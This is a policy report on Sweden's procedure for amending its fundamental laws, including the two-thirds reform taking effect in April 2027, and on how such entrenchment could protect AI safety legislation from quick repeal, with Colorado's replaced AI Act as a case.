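# Sweden's Two-Election Amendment Rule as a Model for Protecting AI Safety Law from Rapid Repeal

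## How Sweden changes its fundamental laws

Parliaments, including Sweden's, can usually repeal a law by the same kind of vote that passed it. The Riksdag, Sweden's single-chamber parliament of 349 members, decides ordinary matters by simple majority, which *The Instrument of Government*, the main text of the Swedish constitution, defines as more than half of those voting. If one Riksdag requires AI developers to test their systems before release, the next can drop the requirement in a single vote, without waiting, winning over opponents or putting the question to voters first.

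That obligation would be a small part of AI safety law, the legislation that gives those who build or use AI systems duties such as testing, reporting or risk management, and gives a public body power to enforce them. Entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to change than an ordinary statute. A constitution can entrench a rule by imposing a delay, requiring a supermajority (a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds) or forbidding amendment altogether.

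Sweden entrenches its constitution mainly by delay. Two separately elected parliaments must pass the same text, with a general election between the two votes. The "two" in "two-election rule" refers to the elections that produced the two parliaments, only one of which falls between the votes. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag voted to also require, from 1 April 2027, that two thirds of all members approve the text in the second vote.

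The politicians behind the change were concerned with democracy and the courts. This report applies their approach to AI safety law and does not describe an existing campaign to do so. The approach also has a built-in limit, which the Christian Democrats described in *25 forslag Fullstandiga svar fran partierna* (2026), a collection of party answers from the weeks before that year's election. The party wrote that no Riksdag can bind later ones, and that a future legislature could amend even a clause that declared itself permanent. Fundamental law is still harder and slower to change than other law, which the party considered a protection for democracy.

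### The four fundamental laws

Sweden's constitution consists of four fundamental laws. The Instrument of Government sets out how the Riksdag, the government and the courts work, and lists basic rights. The Act of Succession governs succession to the throne. The Freedom of the Press Act protects printed media and gives the public access to official documents, and the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression protects radio, television, film and similar media. According to the Riksdag's public guide *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), all four stand above other laws, which may never conflict with them. The Riksdag Act, which covers parliamentary procedure, has a status between that of a fundamental law and an ordinary one.

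Sweden amends all four of its fundamental laws by the same procedure. According to the guide, the procedure is meant to allow time for reflection, so that the consequences of a constitutional change are thought through with extra care.

### The procedure until 1 April 2027

Chapter 8 of the Instrument of Government lays down the steps.

1. The government, or a member of the Riksdag, introduces the proposal. At least nine months must pass between the first notification of the matter in the chamber and election day.
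2. The Committee on the Constitution, which has 17 members, prepares the matter. It can waive the nine-month limit if five sixths of its members agree.
3. The Riksdag takes its first decision. If more than half of those voting support the text, it becomes a pending proposal (in Swedish *vilande*, "resting").
4. Sweden holds a general election, and the new Riksdag convenes, normally on the fifteenth day after election day.
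5. The new Riksdag takes the second decision, on identical wording and again by more than half of those voting.

Five sixths of 17 is a little over 14, so a waiver takes 15 committee members, and three who refuse can stop it.

Because both decisions must use identical wording, the new Riksdag can only adopt or reject a proposal, as the Riksdag notes in its official list of the proposals that awaited the 2026 election. For example, one package on that list combined a constitutional right to abortion with new powers for parliament to pass laws stripping some dual nationals of Swedish citizenship and limiting freedom of association for groups engaged in serious crime for profit. According to the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026), the Left Party and the Green Party objected to parts of the package, including the citizenship clause,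 which they thought went too far. At the second decision, they could not vote to remove that clause and keep the rest. The Riksdag adopted the whole package on 11 November 2026 by 292 votes to 51, as reported in New Vision's *Sweden amends constitution to allow revoking citizenship of dual nationals* (2026).

While one proposal is pending, the Riksdag may not adopt a conflicting one as pending unless it rejects the earlier proposal at the same time. A majority that wants to correct a drafting mistake after the first decision must therefore start again with a new first decision. If it notices the mistake only after the election, it must also wait for another election.

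Each vote requires a majority of only the members who vote yes or no. Abstentions and absences do not count, so a text can become fundamental law with the support of fewer than half of the 349 members.

An extra election counts as the election between the two votes, because the amendment rule requires only "elections to the Riksdag" held throughout the country. Ordinary elections take place every four years, but the government can call an extra one in between, to be held within three months of its decision. It cannot do so until three months after a new Riksdag first convenes, and a caretaker government cannot do so at all. The Riksdag can also force an extra election by rejecting the Speaker's candidates for prime minister four times. An extra election does not change the date of the next ordinary election, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Swedish general election*.

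### The referendum option

Members who lose the first vote can still seek a referendum on the pending proposal. One tenth of the Riksdag (35 members) must move for it within fifteen days of that vote. The motion goes to the chamber without a committee stage, and if one third of all members (117) support it, the referendum takes place on the same day as the general election.

Voters can use the referendum to stop an amendment but not to enact one. The proposal falls if a majority of those taking part in the referendum vote no and the no votes exceed half of the valid votes in the general election held the same day. Otherwise it goes to the new Riksdag, which can still reject it. The second condition guards against rejection on a low turnout. In the 2026 election 6,834,413 people voted, according to *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026), so a referendum held that day would have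 needed about 3.4 million no votes to reject a proposal.

The Sweden Democrats tried to use the option against the two-thirds requirement itself. The Riksdag had taken its first decision on the new amendment rule on 1 October 2025. On 15 October, a day before the time ran out, 38 of the party's members asked for a referendum, slightly more than the 35 they needed. The chamber voted on 21 October. According to the Riksdag's notice of the result, 70 members voted yes, 257 voted no and 22 were absent, which left the request 47 votes short of 117. (The same notice gives the current majority for amendments as at least half of all members. That is a mistake: until April 2027 the Instrument of Government asks for more than half of those voting.)

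### The procedure from 1 April 2027

The reform keeps the two decisions, the identical wording and the election between them. It changes the majorities and the calendar.

| | Until 1 April 2027 | From 1 April 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | More than half of those voting | More than half of all members (175) |
| Second decision | More than half of those voting | At least two thirds of all members (233) |
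| Notification in the chamber | Nine months before the election | Ten months before the election |
| First decision, latest date | No limit | Four months before the election |
| Waiver of the time limits | Five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution | The same, now covering both limits |

The new article requires "more than half" of the members for the first decision, while official summaries describe the threshold as "at least half". With 349 members, both mean 175 votes. The larger change is that the thresholds now refer to all members, not only those voting, so an absence or abstention will in effect count as a no. The Riksdag will also have to count votes on every constitutional amendment. Until now, the Speaker could declare one adopted by acclamation if nobody asked for a count.

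By the time the government calls an extra election, the four-month limit for a new first decision has already passed, because the election must take place within three months of the call. Only proposals pending before the call can go through at that election, unless the Committee on the Constitution grants a waiver.

The government set out its reasons in a bill, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* ("Strengthened protection for democracy and the independence of the courts"; Regeringen, 2025). It notes that Swedish parties have long sought broad agreement before changing the constitution. Since 1975, 90 laws have enacted or amended fundamental law, and the Riksdag passed about half of them by acclamation. When members did vote, nearly nine in ten changes had the support of more than three quarters of those voting, and almost all had more than two thirds. But no rule required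 broad agreement, so a narrow majority could at any time have rewritten central parts of the constitution to strengthen its own position, as long as it kept its majority through one election.

The government conceded that no party in the Riksdag questioned the custom and that it foresaw no challenge to it. But it wrote that constitutional changes in several other countries had come suddenly, and that politicians had often presented them as legitimate, necessary and in line with the will of the people. It said Sweden could not rule out the same development, and that a higher threshold might help the system survive such a low point in its democracy.

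The voting record suggests that a two-thirds threshold would rarely have stopped an amendment in the past fifty years. The government cited this record in response to political scientists at Stockholm University, who feared that a rigid procedure would make the fundamental laws less and less relevant. But the figures cover only proposals that reached a second vote under a custom of consensus, so they don't show how many divisive proposals were never brought forward. They also measure shares of those voting, not of all members of parliament.

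Several details of the design drew objections, and the government's answers bear on any attempt to copy it.

Civil Rights Defenders, a human rights organisation, wanted changes to fundamental rights to require a supermajority at both votes, and the Swedish Union of Journalists took a similar position. The union warned that a low threshold at the first vote would encourage parties to pass proposals that then fail at the second, which would reduce public trust. The government replied that one third of the Riksdag can already demand a referendum after the first decision, which gives the majority a strong reason to seek broad support early. It also wanted an ordinary majority to still be able to start a reform and then use the election campaign to persuade voters.

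The Publicists' Club, a Swedish press association, asked for a three-quarters majority at the second vote. The government agreed that past voting figures would have allowed this, but thought it would give too much power to a small minority. Political scientists at Umeå University objected that any supermajority requirement limits the ability of the popular will to prevail. The government accepted that this was so "to some extent" but argued that the limit was no greater than protecting democracy required.

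Civil Rights Defenders and the Swedish section of the International Commission of Jurists wanted to make the basic provisions on democracy and human rights unamendable. The government responded that even basic rights sometimes need adjusting to new challenges, and that if parliament could not adjust them with broad support, the fundamental laws would risk becoming outdated and losing part of their meaning.

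Counting all members met less resistance. One worry was that too few members might be able to reach the chamber in an emergency. The government answered that the constitution may matter most in troubled times, and that a decision to change it most needs the support of a reassuring share of the people's representatives at such times.

The Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) set out the reasons for the new time limits in *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, its report on the bill before the first vote. The nine-month limit runs from notification, and a proposal can change while the Riksdag works on it. Voters may therefore learn the final wording, and which parties support it, only when the Riksdag takes the first decision. Until 2027 the Riksdag can take that decision days before an election. It has usually acted in good time, so the government presented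 the four-month limit as a precaution in case that changes, and as a help to the officials who would have to organise a referendum. The extra month for notification lets the committee meet the new deadline without rushing its work. A waiver remains possible for the occasional case in which parties agree on an amendment but its preparation takes too long, since missing the deadline would otherwise delay the amendment past another election.

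### The vote of 4 November 2026

The second decision on the reform came seven weeks after the 2026 election. Seven of the eight parties supported it.

| Party | Yes | No | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Democrats | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderates | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden Democrats | 0 | 61 | 1 |
| Left Party | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Christian Democrats | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Green Party | 22 | 0 | 0 |
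| Liberals | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 284 | 61 | 4 |

The party figures come from the official record, Konstitutionsutskottet's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), and the total of 284 comes from Teige's *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (2026). The Green and Liberal rows follow from that total, which is possible only if all 41 members of those two parties voted yes.

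The old rule still applied, so the reform needed only a majority of the 345 members who voted. It received votes from 81 per cent of the whole chamber, 51 more than its own two-thirds rule would have required.

The Sweden Democrats had explained their opposition a year earlier, in a reservation to the committee's report. Michael Rubbestad and Fredrik Lindahl, the party's members on the committee, wrote that two votes with an election in between already gave the fundamental laws strong protection. They argued that a general two-thirds requirement would let a fairly small minority block necessary, urgent or merely technical changes even when a majority of the chamber wanted them. They were open to stronger protection for a narrower set of provisions, so the dispute was more about what to protect than whether to protect anything. Their objection is relevant to AI law, much of which is both urgent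 and technical.

### How long recent amendments took

Seven proposals awaited the Riksdag elected on 13 September 2026. Besides the amendment rule and the abortion package, they covered the parliamentary ombudsmen, hate speech, crisis powers, accessibility requirements for media, and public access to material that the police seize or copy. Those with known dates for both votes differ widely in speed.

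| Proposal | First decision | Second decision | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | 4 November 2026 | About 3 years 5 months |
| Hate speech | May 2024 | 4 November 2026 | About 2 years 6 months |
| Amendment rule and courts | 1 October 2025 | 4 November 2026 | 13 months |
| Abortion, citizenship, association | 20 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Under 6 months |

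The ombudsman proposal makes it harder to dismiss the officials who supervise public authorities on the Riksdag's behalf. Removing one will require the support of three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members. The first vote took place in June 2023, and the change takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Karpmyr 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*). The process takes three and a half years because the first vote came early in a parliamentary term and the proposal then had to wait for the term to end. There is no sign that the subject itself required that much deliberation.

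The abortion package went through in 175 days because the Riksdag took the first decision less than four months before the election (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026). It voted on 20 May 2026, a week after the deadline that the new limit would have set. Under that limit, the package would have needed either an earlier place in the chamber's calendar or a waiver from 15 of the 17 committee members. A waiver was possible, because blocking it would have taken three refusals, and the Left Party and the Green Party had only one seat each when the committee reported on the amendment rule in September 2025. The new limit would therefore probably have moved the vote by a few days rather than delayed the amendment until after another election, though that depends on how the other parties' committee members would have voted.

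The time between the votes also leaves out much of the work. For the amendment rule it was 13 months, and the Riksdag's notice of the first vote, *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*, already gave 1 April 2027 as the starting date. But the work began in February 2020, when the government of the day appointed a cross-party committee to study the question. The committee reported in March 2023, the bill followed in April 2025, and the new rule will take effect a little more than seven years after the committee was appointed. Parties that agree on a simple text can move faster, but the two votes may be the shorter part of the process when parties have to negotiate the wording first.

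### An AI provision and its repeal, with dates

A hypothetical clause in the Instrument of Government would guarantee an independent authority the power to inspect developers of advanced AI systems. Its supporters introduce it in the Riksdag on 15 December 2026. The clause passes and takes effect on 1 January 2031. In January 2032, a government that finds the inspections too burdensome proposes to repeal it. Sweden holds ordinary elections on the second Sunday of September. The following dates assume that no extra election intervenes and that the committee grants no waiver.

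| Step | Adopting the clause | Repealing the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | 15 December 2026 (last possible date: 8 November 2029) | January 2032 (last possible date: 10 November 2033) |
| First decision, earliest | Early 2027, after committee work | Spring 2032, after committee work |
| First decision, latest | 8 May 2030 | 10 May 2034 |
| Election | 8 September 2030 | 10 September 2034 |
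| Second decision, earliest | 23 September 2030 | 25 September 2034 |
| Second decision, latest | September 2034 | September 2038 |

The newly elected Riksdag must settle the pending proposals it inherits before its mandate ends, when the next Riksdag convenes. It can take the second decision well before the latest date. The Riksdag elected in 2026 took the four second decisions in the earlier table within two months of the election.

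If the inspection power had rested on an ordinary statute, the government of January 2032 could have repealed it that spring with a simple majority. Under the clause, it must keep its first majority of 175, go through the 2034 election and then find 233 votes for the same text.

Supporters of the clause face the same two-thirds requirement in 2030. If they win the first vote before 1 April 2027, they need only a majority of those voting at that stage, but the second vote comes long after the new rule has taken effect. As Konstitutionsutskottet describes it, the reform's only transitional provision concerns the retirement age of judges, so a proposal already pending in April 2027 will apparently need two thirds as well. Anyone who now wants to put an AI safeguard into Swedish fundamental law therefore needs a coalition of 233 members, and a minority too small to pass its own laws may be able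 to block it.

An extra election could shorten both timetables. One was a real possibility in November 2026, since the September election had been inconclusive and, as New Vision reported, the next government had yet to present the bill that would implement the citizenship amendment. After notification on 15 December 2026 and a ten-month wait, an extra election held from mid-October 2027 would qualify, provided that the Riksdag had taken its first decision by mid-June. The new Riksdag could then adopt the clause from the beginning of November 2027, almost three years sooner than on the ordinary calendar. A repeal proposal from January 2032 could likewise reach its second decision before the end of that year. A committee waiver could shorten the wait further, but 15 of the committee's 17 members would have to agree.

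If elections follow the ordinary calendar, the length of the delay depends on when in the term a government introduces its repeal. A government that does so on 10 November 2033, the last permitted day, can hold the second vote ten and a half months later. If it introduces the repeal a day later, it must wait for the election of 12 September 2038, and the second vote can come no earlier than 27 September 2038, almost five years after the repeal was introduced.

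## What a delay stops and what a two-thirds majority stops

Until April 2027, Sweden protects its constitution by delay alone. The reform then adds a two-thirds requirement, which stops a different kind of majority. A delay that includes an election stops a majority that has lost too many seats by the second vote, but not one that wins 176 seats both times. A two-thirds requirement stops a 176-seat majority however many elections it wins. Without a delay, though, a coalition that had just won 233 seats could meet that requirement and repeal a protected law in its first week.

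The Riksdag can already change the main provisions of the Riksdag Act either by two decisions with an election between them or by a single decision with a larger majority. According to Konstitutionsutskottet, from April 2027 the two-decision route will require two thirds of all members (233 votes) at the second decision, and the single-decision route will require three quarters of all members (262 votes). An extra 29 votes will therefore let a coalition make the change without waiting for an election. A larger majority can't replace the election when the Riksdag changes any of the four fundamental laws.

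### Counting to 233

A two-thirds majority of the 349 members requires at least 233 votes. To defeat a proposal at the first decision, its opponents need 175 members to vote no, abstain or stay away. At the second decision, the blocking minority is 117, since that leaves at most 232 in favour.

One third of the members (117) can send a pending proposal to a referendum, but under the old rule they could not defeat it themselves. From April 2027, the same number of members in the newly elected Riksdag can defeat it without a referendum.

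Party sizes in the present Riksdag determine which parties could together gather 233 votes, or 117. These sizes come from the roll call in Riksdagen's *En grundlagsskyddad aborträtt samt utökade möjligheter att begränsa föreningsfriheten*, the record of the November 2026 vote on abortion and citizenship. The Social Democrats have 99 seats, the Moderates 70, the Sweden Democrats 62, the Left Party 30, the Centre Party 25, the Christian Democrats and the Greens 22 each, and the Liberals 19.

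| Parties voting yes | Seats | First decision (175) | Second decision (233) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Democrats, Moderates | 169 | 6 short | 64 short |
| Moderates, Sweden Democrats, Christian Democrats, Liberals | 173 | 2 short | 60 short |
| Social Democrats, Left, Centre, Greens | 176 | Passes | 57 short |
| Social Democrats, Moderates, Sweden Democrats | 231 | Passes | 2 short |
| All except the Social Democrats | 250 | Passes | Passes |
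| All except the Sweden Democrats | 287 | Passes | Passes |

A two-thirds majority takes 233 votes, two more than the three largest parties have together. No party can block an amendment alone, but the Social Democrats need only 18 more votes to do so, and every other party has at least 19. An amendment the Social Democrats oppose therefore needs the support of all seven other parties. Without the Liberals, the smallest party, it could get at most 231 votes.

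Under the old rule, the four parties with 176 seats between them could have rewritten the constitution on their own if they agreed on a text and kept their majority through one election. The new rule prevents any coalition of that size from doing this alone.

### Four majorities that want a repeal

Suppose the inspection clause imagined earlier is in the Instrument of Government and a majority wants to remove it. The table shows four such majorities, with their seats before and after the election, and assumes every member votes. If an ordinary statute granted the inspection power instead, all four could repeal it at once.

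| Majority for repeal | Seats before, then after | Delay only (rule until April 2027) | Two thirds only (one vote, no election) | Both (rule from April 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 180, then 165 | Fails after the election | Fails, 53 short | Fails after the election |
| Narrowly re-elected | 180, then 178 | Repeals after the election | Fails, 53 short | Fails, 55 short |
| Broadly re-elected | 240, then 236 | Repeals after the election | Repeals at once | Repeals after the election |
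| Narrow, with a first vote just before the election | 180, then 178 | Repeals within weeks | Fails, 53 short | Must vote four months before the election, then fails, 55 short |

The delay is meant to stop a short-lived majority from changing the constitution. In the government's view, as Konstitutionsutskottet summarises it, the Swedish procedure gives some guarantee that the system of government changes only if a stable majority of voters accepts it. The guarantee is loose because voters in a general election weigh many issues at once. The governing parties may have lost their 15 seats over taxes or crime, while hardly any voter thought about AI inspections. The clause would then survive for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could be repealed in the same way if a government wins re-election on other issues and then completes its repeal.

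A delay only postpones repeal by a narrowly re-elected majority. Under a two-thirds requirement, that majority could win every election for twenty years with 178 seats and still be unable to repeal the clause. The clause's defenders would need only about a third of the seats to block repeal, instead of about half under the old rule.

In the debate before the first vote on the reform, Martin Westmont of the Sweden Democrats objected that the two-thirds requirement would give a third of the members a veto whatever the election result, which he said went against the majority principle at the heart of representative democracy (Riksdagen, 2025). Hans Ekström of the Social Democrats had opened the debate by criticising that position. He said the Sweden Democrats apparently considered one third a small minority and were turning against the Swedish tradition of seeking broad majorities. Westmont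 was right about the arithmetic, but Ekström had also noted that the committee behind the proposal found two-thirds support to be Swedish practice already.

Neither device can permanently stop a large majority that wins re-election. In the same debate, the Moderate Ulrik Nilsson said that some states had used a so-called constitutional majority to make sweeping changes that did democracy no good. A two-thirds threshold gives no protection from a party that reaches it. A delay still helps, especially when the large majority is new. If a coalition wins 240 seats and no repeal is pending, it must first vote for repeal itself and then wait for the next election, which may be almost four years away. During that time the coalition may shrink, or the inspections may prove useful. A two-thirds rule without an election would not give the clause that time.

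The last majority in the table times its votes around the election. Under the old rule the Riksdag can take its first decision days before an election. With the election on 8 September 2030, for example, it could have voted on 2 September and again on 23 September. Three weeks is too short for a passing mood to fade. The majority still has to survive the election, but it can choose to face voters when it is most popular and before they have had time to study the text. The new four-month limit extends the three weeks to at least 138 days. This partly fixes a weakness that the two-thirds requirement never had, because that requirement doesn't depend on the date.

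Under the new rule, the size of a majority before the election doesn't matter as long as the first decision gets at least 175 votes. A coalition that grows from 180 seats to 236 can pass an amendment, while one that shrinks from 240 to 200 cannot, although it could have under the old rule.

### Adopting a harder rule by an easier one

The November 2026 reform passed under the old amendment rule, so 173 votes would have been enough. Undoing it will take 233, because the amendment rule is part of the Instrument of Government and is therefore subject to the new two-thirds threshold.

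One objection is that if a simple majority can impose a two-thirds requirement, a government with a narrow lead can write its own policies into the constitution and then raise the threshold for changing them. A later government with 178 votes could not remove policies that passed with 176. Under the old rule, the only obstacle to such a plan was the election between the two votes.

The Swedish reform avoids the charge in practice, since 284 members voted for it. The Sweden Democrats, with 62 seats, would have been 55 short of a blocking minority had the new threshold already applied. But the law did not require that margin, which came from the parties, and the same wording would have been equally valid with 173 votes.

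A simple remedy is to require the same majority to adopt a protected provision as to repeal it. From April 2027, Sweden does this for all additions to fundamental law, so an AI clause would need 233 votes to adopt and 233 to repeal. A legislature that starts from simple majorities would have to state this requirement explicitly, and would be wise to pass the protective rule itself by the same majority. Otherwise the losing side can say, with some justification, that it is bound by a threshold the winners never had to meet.

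### The price of entry

Because adding a clause to the constitution and removing one both take a two-thirds majority, the rule preserves whatever exists when neither side has 233 votes. Suppose that 200 members want an inspection clause and 149 do not. The supporters are 33 votes short of adding it, but if it were already in the constitution, the opponents would be far from able to remove it. The same is true at any level of support from 117 to 232. Swedish fundamental law contains no such clause today, so for now the two-thirds requirement favours those who want to keep AI oversight out of the constitution.

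Westmont cited AI as a reason for a lower threshold. He said that Sweden must be able to act resolutely against threats such as AI-generated content and global disinformation, and that a standing minority veto would weaken that ability. He also named reforms that the new two-thirds threshold might make impossible, including measures against organised crime and the withdrawal of citizenship obtained on false grounds. Thirteen months later the Riksdag adopted amendments on both subjects with 292 votes, 59 more than two thirds. The amendments therefore did not need the lower threshold, but they passed in one package with the right to abortion, so no one can tell how they would have fared alone.

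The delay also slows changes that parliament supports, as the new hate speech provision shows. Parliament wanted an express ban on denying the Holocaust and certain other international crimes, both in the ordinary criminal code and in the Freedom of the Press Act. According to the Riksdag's list of pending proposals, the change to the criminal code took effect on 1 July 2024. The matching change to the press law had its first vote in May 2024 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Karpmyr reported. The ban therefore takes two and a half years longer to reach the media that fundamental law protects.

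An AI provision would face a similar wait, and its supporters would have to stay together during it. The amendment reform shows how hard that can be. In March 2023 an all-party committee proposed the two-thirds requirement, and Ruotsi, in *Defending Democracy*, his commentary on the committee's report, noted that no party had dissented. On 14 May 2025 the Sweden Democrats moved to reject that part of the bill. Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, expected the governing parties to ignore the Sweden Democrats, their ally, and rely on the opposition, and they did. The reform had enough support to lose a party of that size. A clause on AI inspections, with a thinner margin and an industry lobbying against it, might fail if even one party withdrew its support.

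It would probably have to pass through a committee of the same kind. Eka, a jurist who chaired the committee that drafted the two-thirds proposal, describes the process in *Att ändra grundlag med hjälp av parlamentariska kommittéer*. Typically, the parties nominate twelve members, roughly in proportion to their seats, and the chair comes from outside politics. Some members have never dealt with the constitutional questions involved, so the work begins with a kind of seminar, which can be fairly long. The committee then surveys the problems without letting the parties lock themselves into positions, narrows the options and bargains, often under heavy time pressure. Few members get all they want. With AI on the agenda, the seminar would have to cover the technology as well as the law.

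Eka finds that a broad assignment makes agreement easier, because each party can win something it cares about. An AI clause might therefore be easier to agree on as one item in a larger settlement. But packages also lose votes. The Sweden Democrats told the chamber in 2025 that they welcomed stronger independence for the courts. In November 2026 they voted against it, because the text joined it to the amendment rule and the new Riksdag could only accept or reject the whole text. Ruotsi had pointed out in June 2025 that splitting the bill in two would avoid this.

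Some members would also oppose an AI clause on principle. Nilsson said in the debate that parties should settle reasonable disagreements by argument and should not use the constitution to secure their own opinions. In his view, fundamental law is for what everyone already agrees on. A general duty to keep dangerous technology under public supervision might meet that standard. A named authority's power to inspect particular companies looks much more like ordinary politics, and the Moderates have 70 of the 117 votes needed to block it.

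### What has happened at second votes in Sweden

The published figures don't show whether an intervening election has ever stopped an amendment. The government's count of 90 laws since 1975 includes only laws that passed. So does the list in the 2020 committee's report, which, according to Eka, sets out every amendment carried through under the present Instrument of Government and the support behind it. A pending proposal that failed at the second vote would appear in neither.

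The latest round fits the pattern of a delay that rarely stops an amendment. Of the seven proposals awaiting it, the Riksdag elected in 2026 adopted three on 4 November. A week later it adopted every constitutional amendment put to a vote that day, as Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*. These included the abortion package and, according to Riksdagen's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026), new rules for government in war and severe crises. At least five of the seven were therefore adopted after an election that gave no clear result.

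The election may have an effect even if few amendments fail, since parties may drop in advance whatever they expect to lose. Eka gives several reasons why parties seek wide support, two of which come from the formal procedure. The first is that forcing a first decision through with a bare majority is politically risky when an election is close. The second is that the referendum option gives the parties behind an amendment a motive to win over at least two thirds of the members. No one had used this option between its introduction in 1980 and the time Eka wrote, but he thinks it has mattered a good deal as a standing pressure to compromise. He interprets it as an unspoken requirement of two-thirds support.

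Swedish governments have customarily sought broader agreement on constitutional amendments than the law requires. Ruotsi writes that they have not historically pursued constitutional reforms that either the Social Democrats or the Moderates opposed. Eka attributes this to the alternation of power between the rival blocs these parties led, since an amendment that only one of them supported could not be expected to survive a change of government. The required election can therefore deter an amendment before the election is held.

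The custom and the new threshold have different requirements. An agreement between the Social Democrats and the Moderates once satisfied custom, but the two parties now have 169 seats between them, 64 votes short of what the law requires. The law would also allow an amendment that the Moderates opposed if the Social Democrats, the Sweden Democrats and enough smaller parties agreed, which custom would have ruled out. The Left Party's Jessica Wetterling told the chamber that the reform established what had long been practice. She was right that parties habitually sought broad agreement, but the new rule does not specify which parties must be part of it.

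*En författning i tiden*, a history of the Instrument of Government's first fifty years by Möller, Bull and colleagues, reports that the great majority of amendments, though not all, followed agreements across the political blocs. But the first decision on the Instrument itself, in 1973, took a fairly long series of divided votes.

Customs can also change when the law does not. Eka recalls that committees used to put forward proposals even when they had failed to agree. In a 1987 report, one committee proposed a longer parliamentary term although all its centre-right members dissented. Later committees have sometimes proposed nothing when they disagreed. The one appointed in 1999 tried several wordings for the protection of property, could not agree on any and gave up. The committee on press freedom appointed in 2018 did the same with a clause to protect the independence of public service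 broadcasting. The formal rule was the same in 1987 as in 2020, so something else must explain why committees became more cautious. The most likely explanation is the growing expectation of consensus, which the government now writes into their instructions.

Custom as well as law would protect an AI clause in Swedish fundamental law, since a government would hesitate to attack it with a bare majority even where the law allowed that. But the same custom could keep an AI clause from being adopted, as it kept the broadcasting clause from ever reaching parliament. A country that copied the Swedish articles without the custom would get only the legal protection.

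### What comparisons between countries can show

Political scientists have tried for three decades to measure whether hard amendment rules lead to fewer amendments. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz 1994) compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries, and scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure by adding up its hurdles. Constitutions with higher scores had fewer amendments per year, and longer constitutions had more. *Amendment Procedures and Constitutional Stability* (Rasch and Congleton 2006) looked at a smaller group of OECD countries and also linked more demanding procedures to fewer amendments.

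Ginsburg and Melton (2015) doubted the link between a country's formal amendment procedure and how often it amends its constitution. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, they used a database of national constitutions to argue that countries differ in "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about how desirable it is to amend a constitution, whatever the issue. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted the amendment rate better than the formal procedure did. The measure is rough, because a country's past rate may reflect its old rules as much as its attitudes, and those rules often resemble the new ones.

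In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), George Tsebelis replied that a strict procedure can prevent amendments but a loose one only permits them, so countries with loose rules should vary widely in how often they amend. He argued that analyses assuming a straight-line relationship would therefore miss the effect of strictness. Using a method that allows for the uneven variation, he found that stricter rules do go with fewer amendments in democracies. Sweden before 2027 fits both sides of this dispute, because its rule was permissive and the parties' habits decided how they used it.

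These studies provide little evidence about intervening elections in particular, because their difficulty scores combine elections, supermajorities, second chambers and referendums into one total. The effect of an election is also hard to isolate because few countries require one between two votes, and some of those add other hurdles, such as Denmark's referendum.

An annual amendment rate is also the wrong measure for a delay. If every amendment takes two years longer, the same number eventually pass, and the average over half a century barely changes. Sweden's 90 laws since 1975 come to almost two a year, though each had to wait for an election. A two-year delay may be all that someone needs to keep an AI safeguard in force through one hostile parliament, but the rate alone could suggest that the Swedish procedure is no obstacle.

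Testing the delay's effect would require a record of proposals that passed a first vote but failed at the second, and of repeals that governments considered but dropped because they could not finish them before an election. The statistical studies count only amendments that passed. They also cover entire constitutions, most of whose provisions concern courts, elections and rights. A rule about a fast-moving industry may attract far more repeal attempts than those provisions do.

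## How AI rules have been repealed or weakened, and what the Swedish rule would have changed

Between January 2025 and July 2026, Colorado, the European Union and the US president each withdrew, replaced or postponed a well-known set of AI rules. None was harder to change than other rules of its kind. From the dates, one can work out when a two-election rule would have allowed each reversal and which rules would have applied until then.

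### Colorado replaces its AI Act before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care or a place at school. The law required developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who used them, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by the software and to report any they discovered to the state's attorney general. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system. Although the law dealt with unfair decisions rather than catastrophic accidents, its duties are typical of an AI safety law.

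Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to revise it spanned two years and three legislative sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site. The regular session of 2025 ended without an agreement. In a special session that August, lawmakers agreed only to move the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In the autumn, a working group of lawmakers, officials and other interested parties took up the revision. On 17 March 2026 the group released a proposal that its members said needed more work.

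On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's law in court as unconstitutional, and on 24 April the US Department of Justice filed a complaint in support of the challenge. The department argued that the law forced companies to speak, pushed them to take race and sex into account, and burdened them unduly. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge issued an order stopping Colorado from enforcing the law.

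The judge had not found the law unconstitutional. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, xAI and the attorney general had agreed on the terms. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until Colorado had finished writing the detailed rules under the law or any law that replaced it. The attorney general would not enforce the law or investigate violations until two weeks after the court ruled on that request.

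Lawmakers introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The House passed it on 9 May, and according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the legislature completed its work on 12 May. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction and 47 days before the 2024 law was due to start, so that law never took effect.

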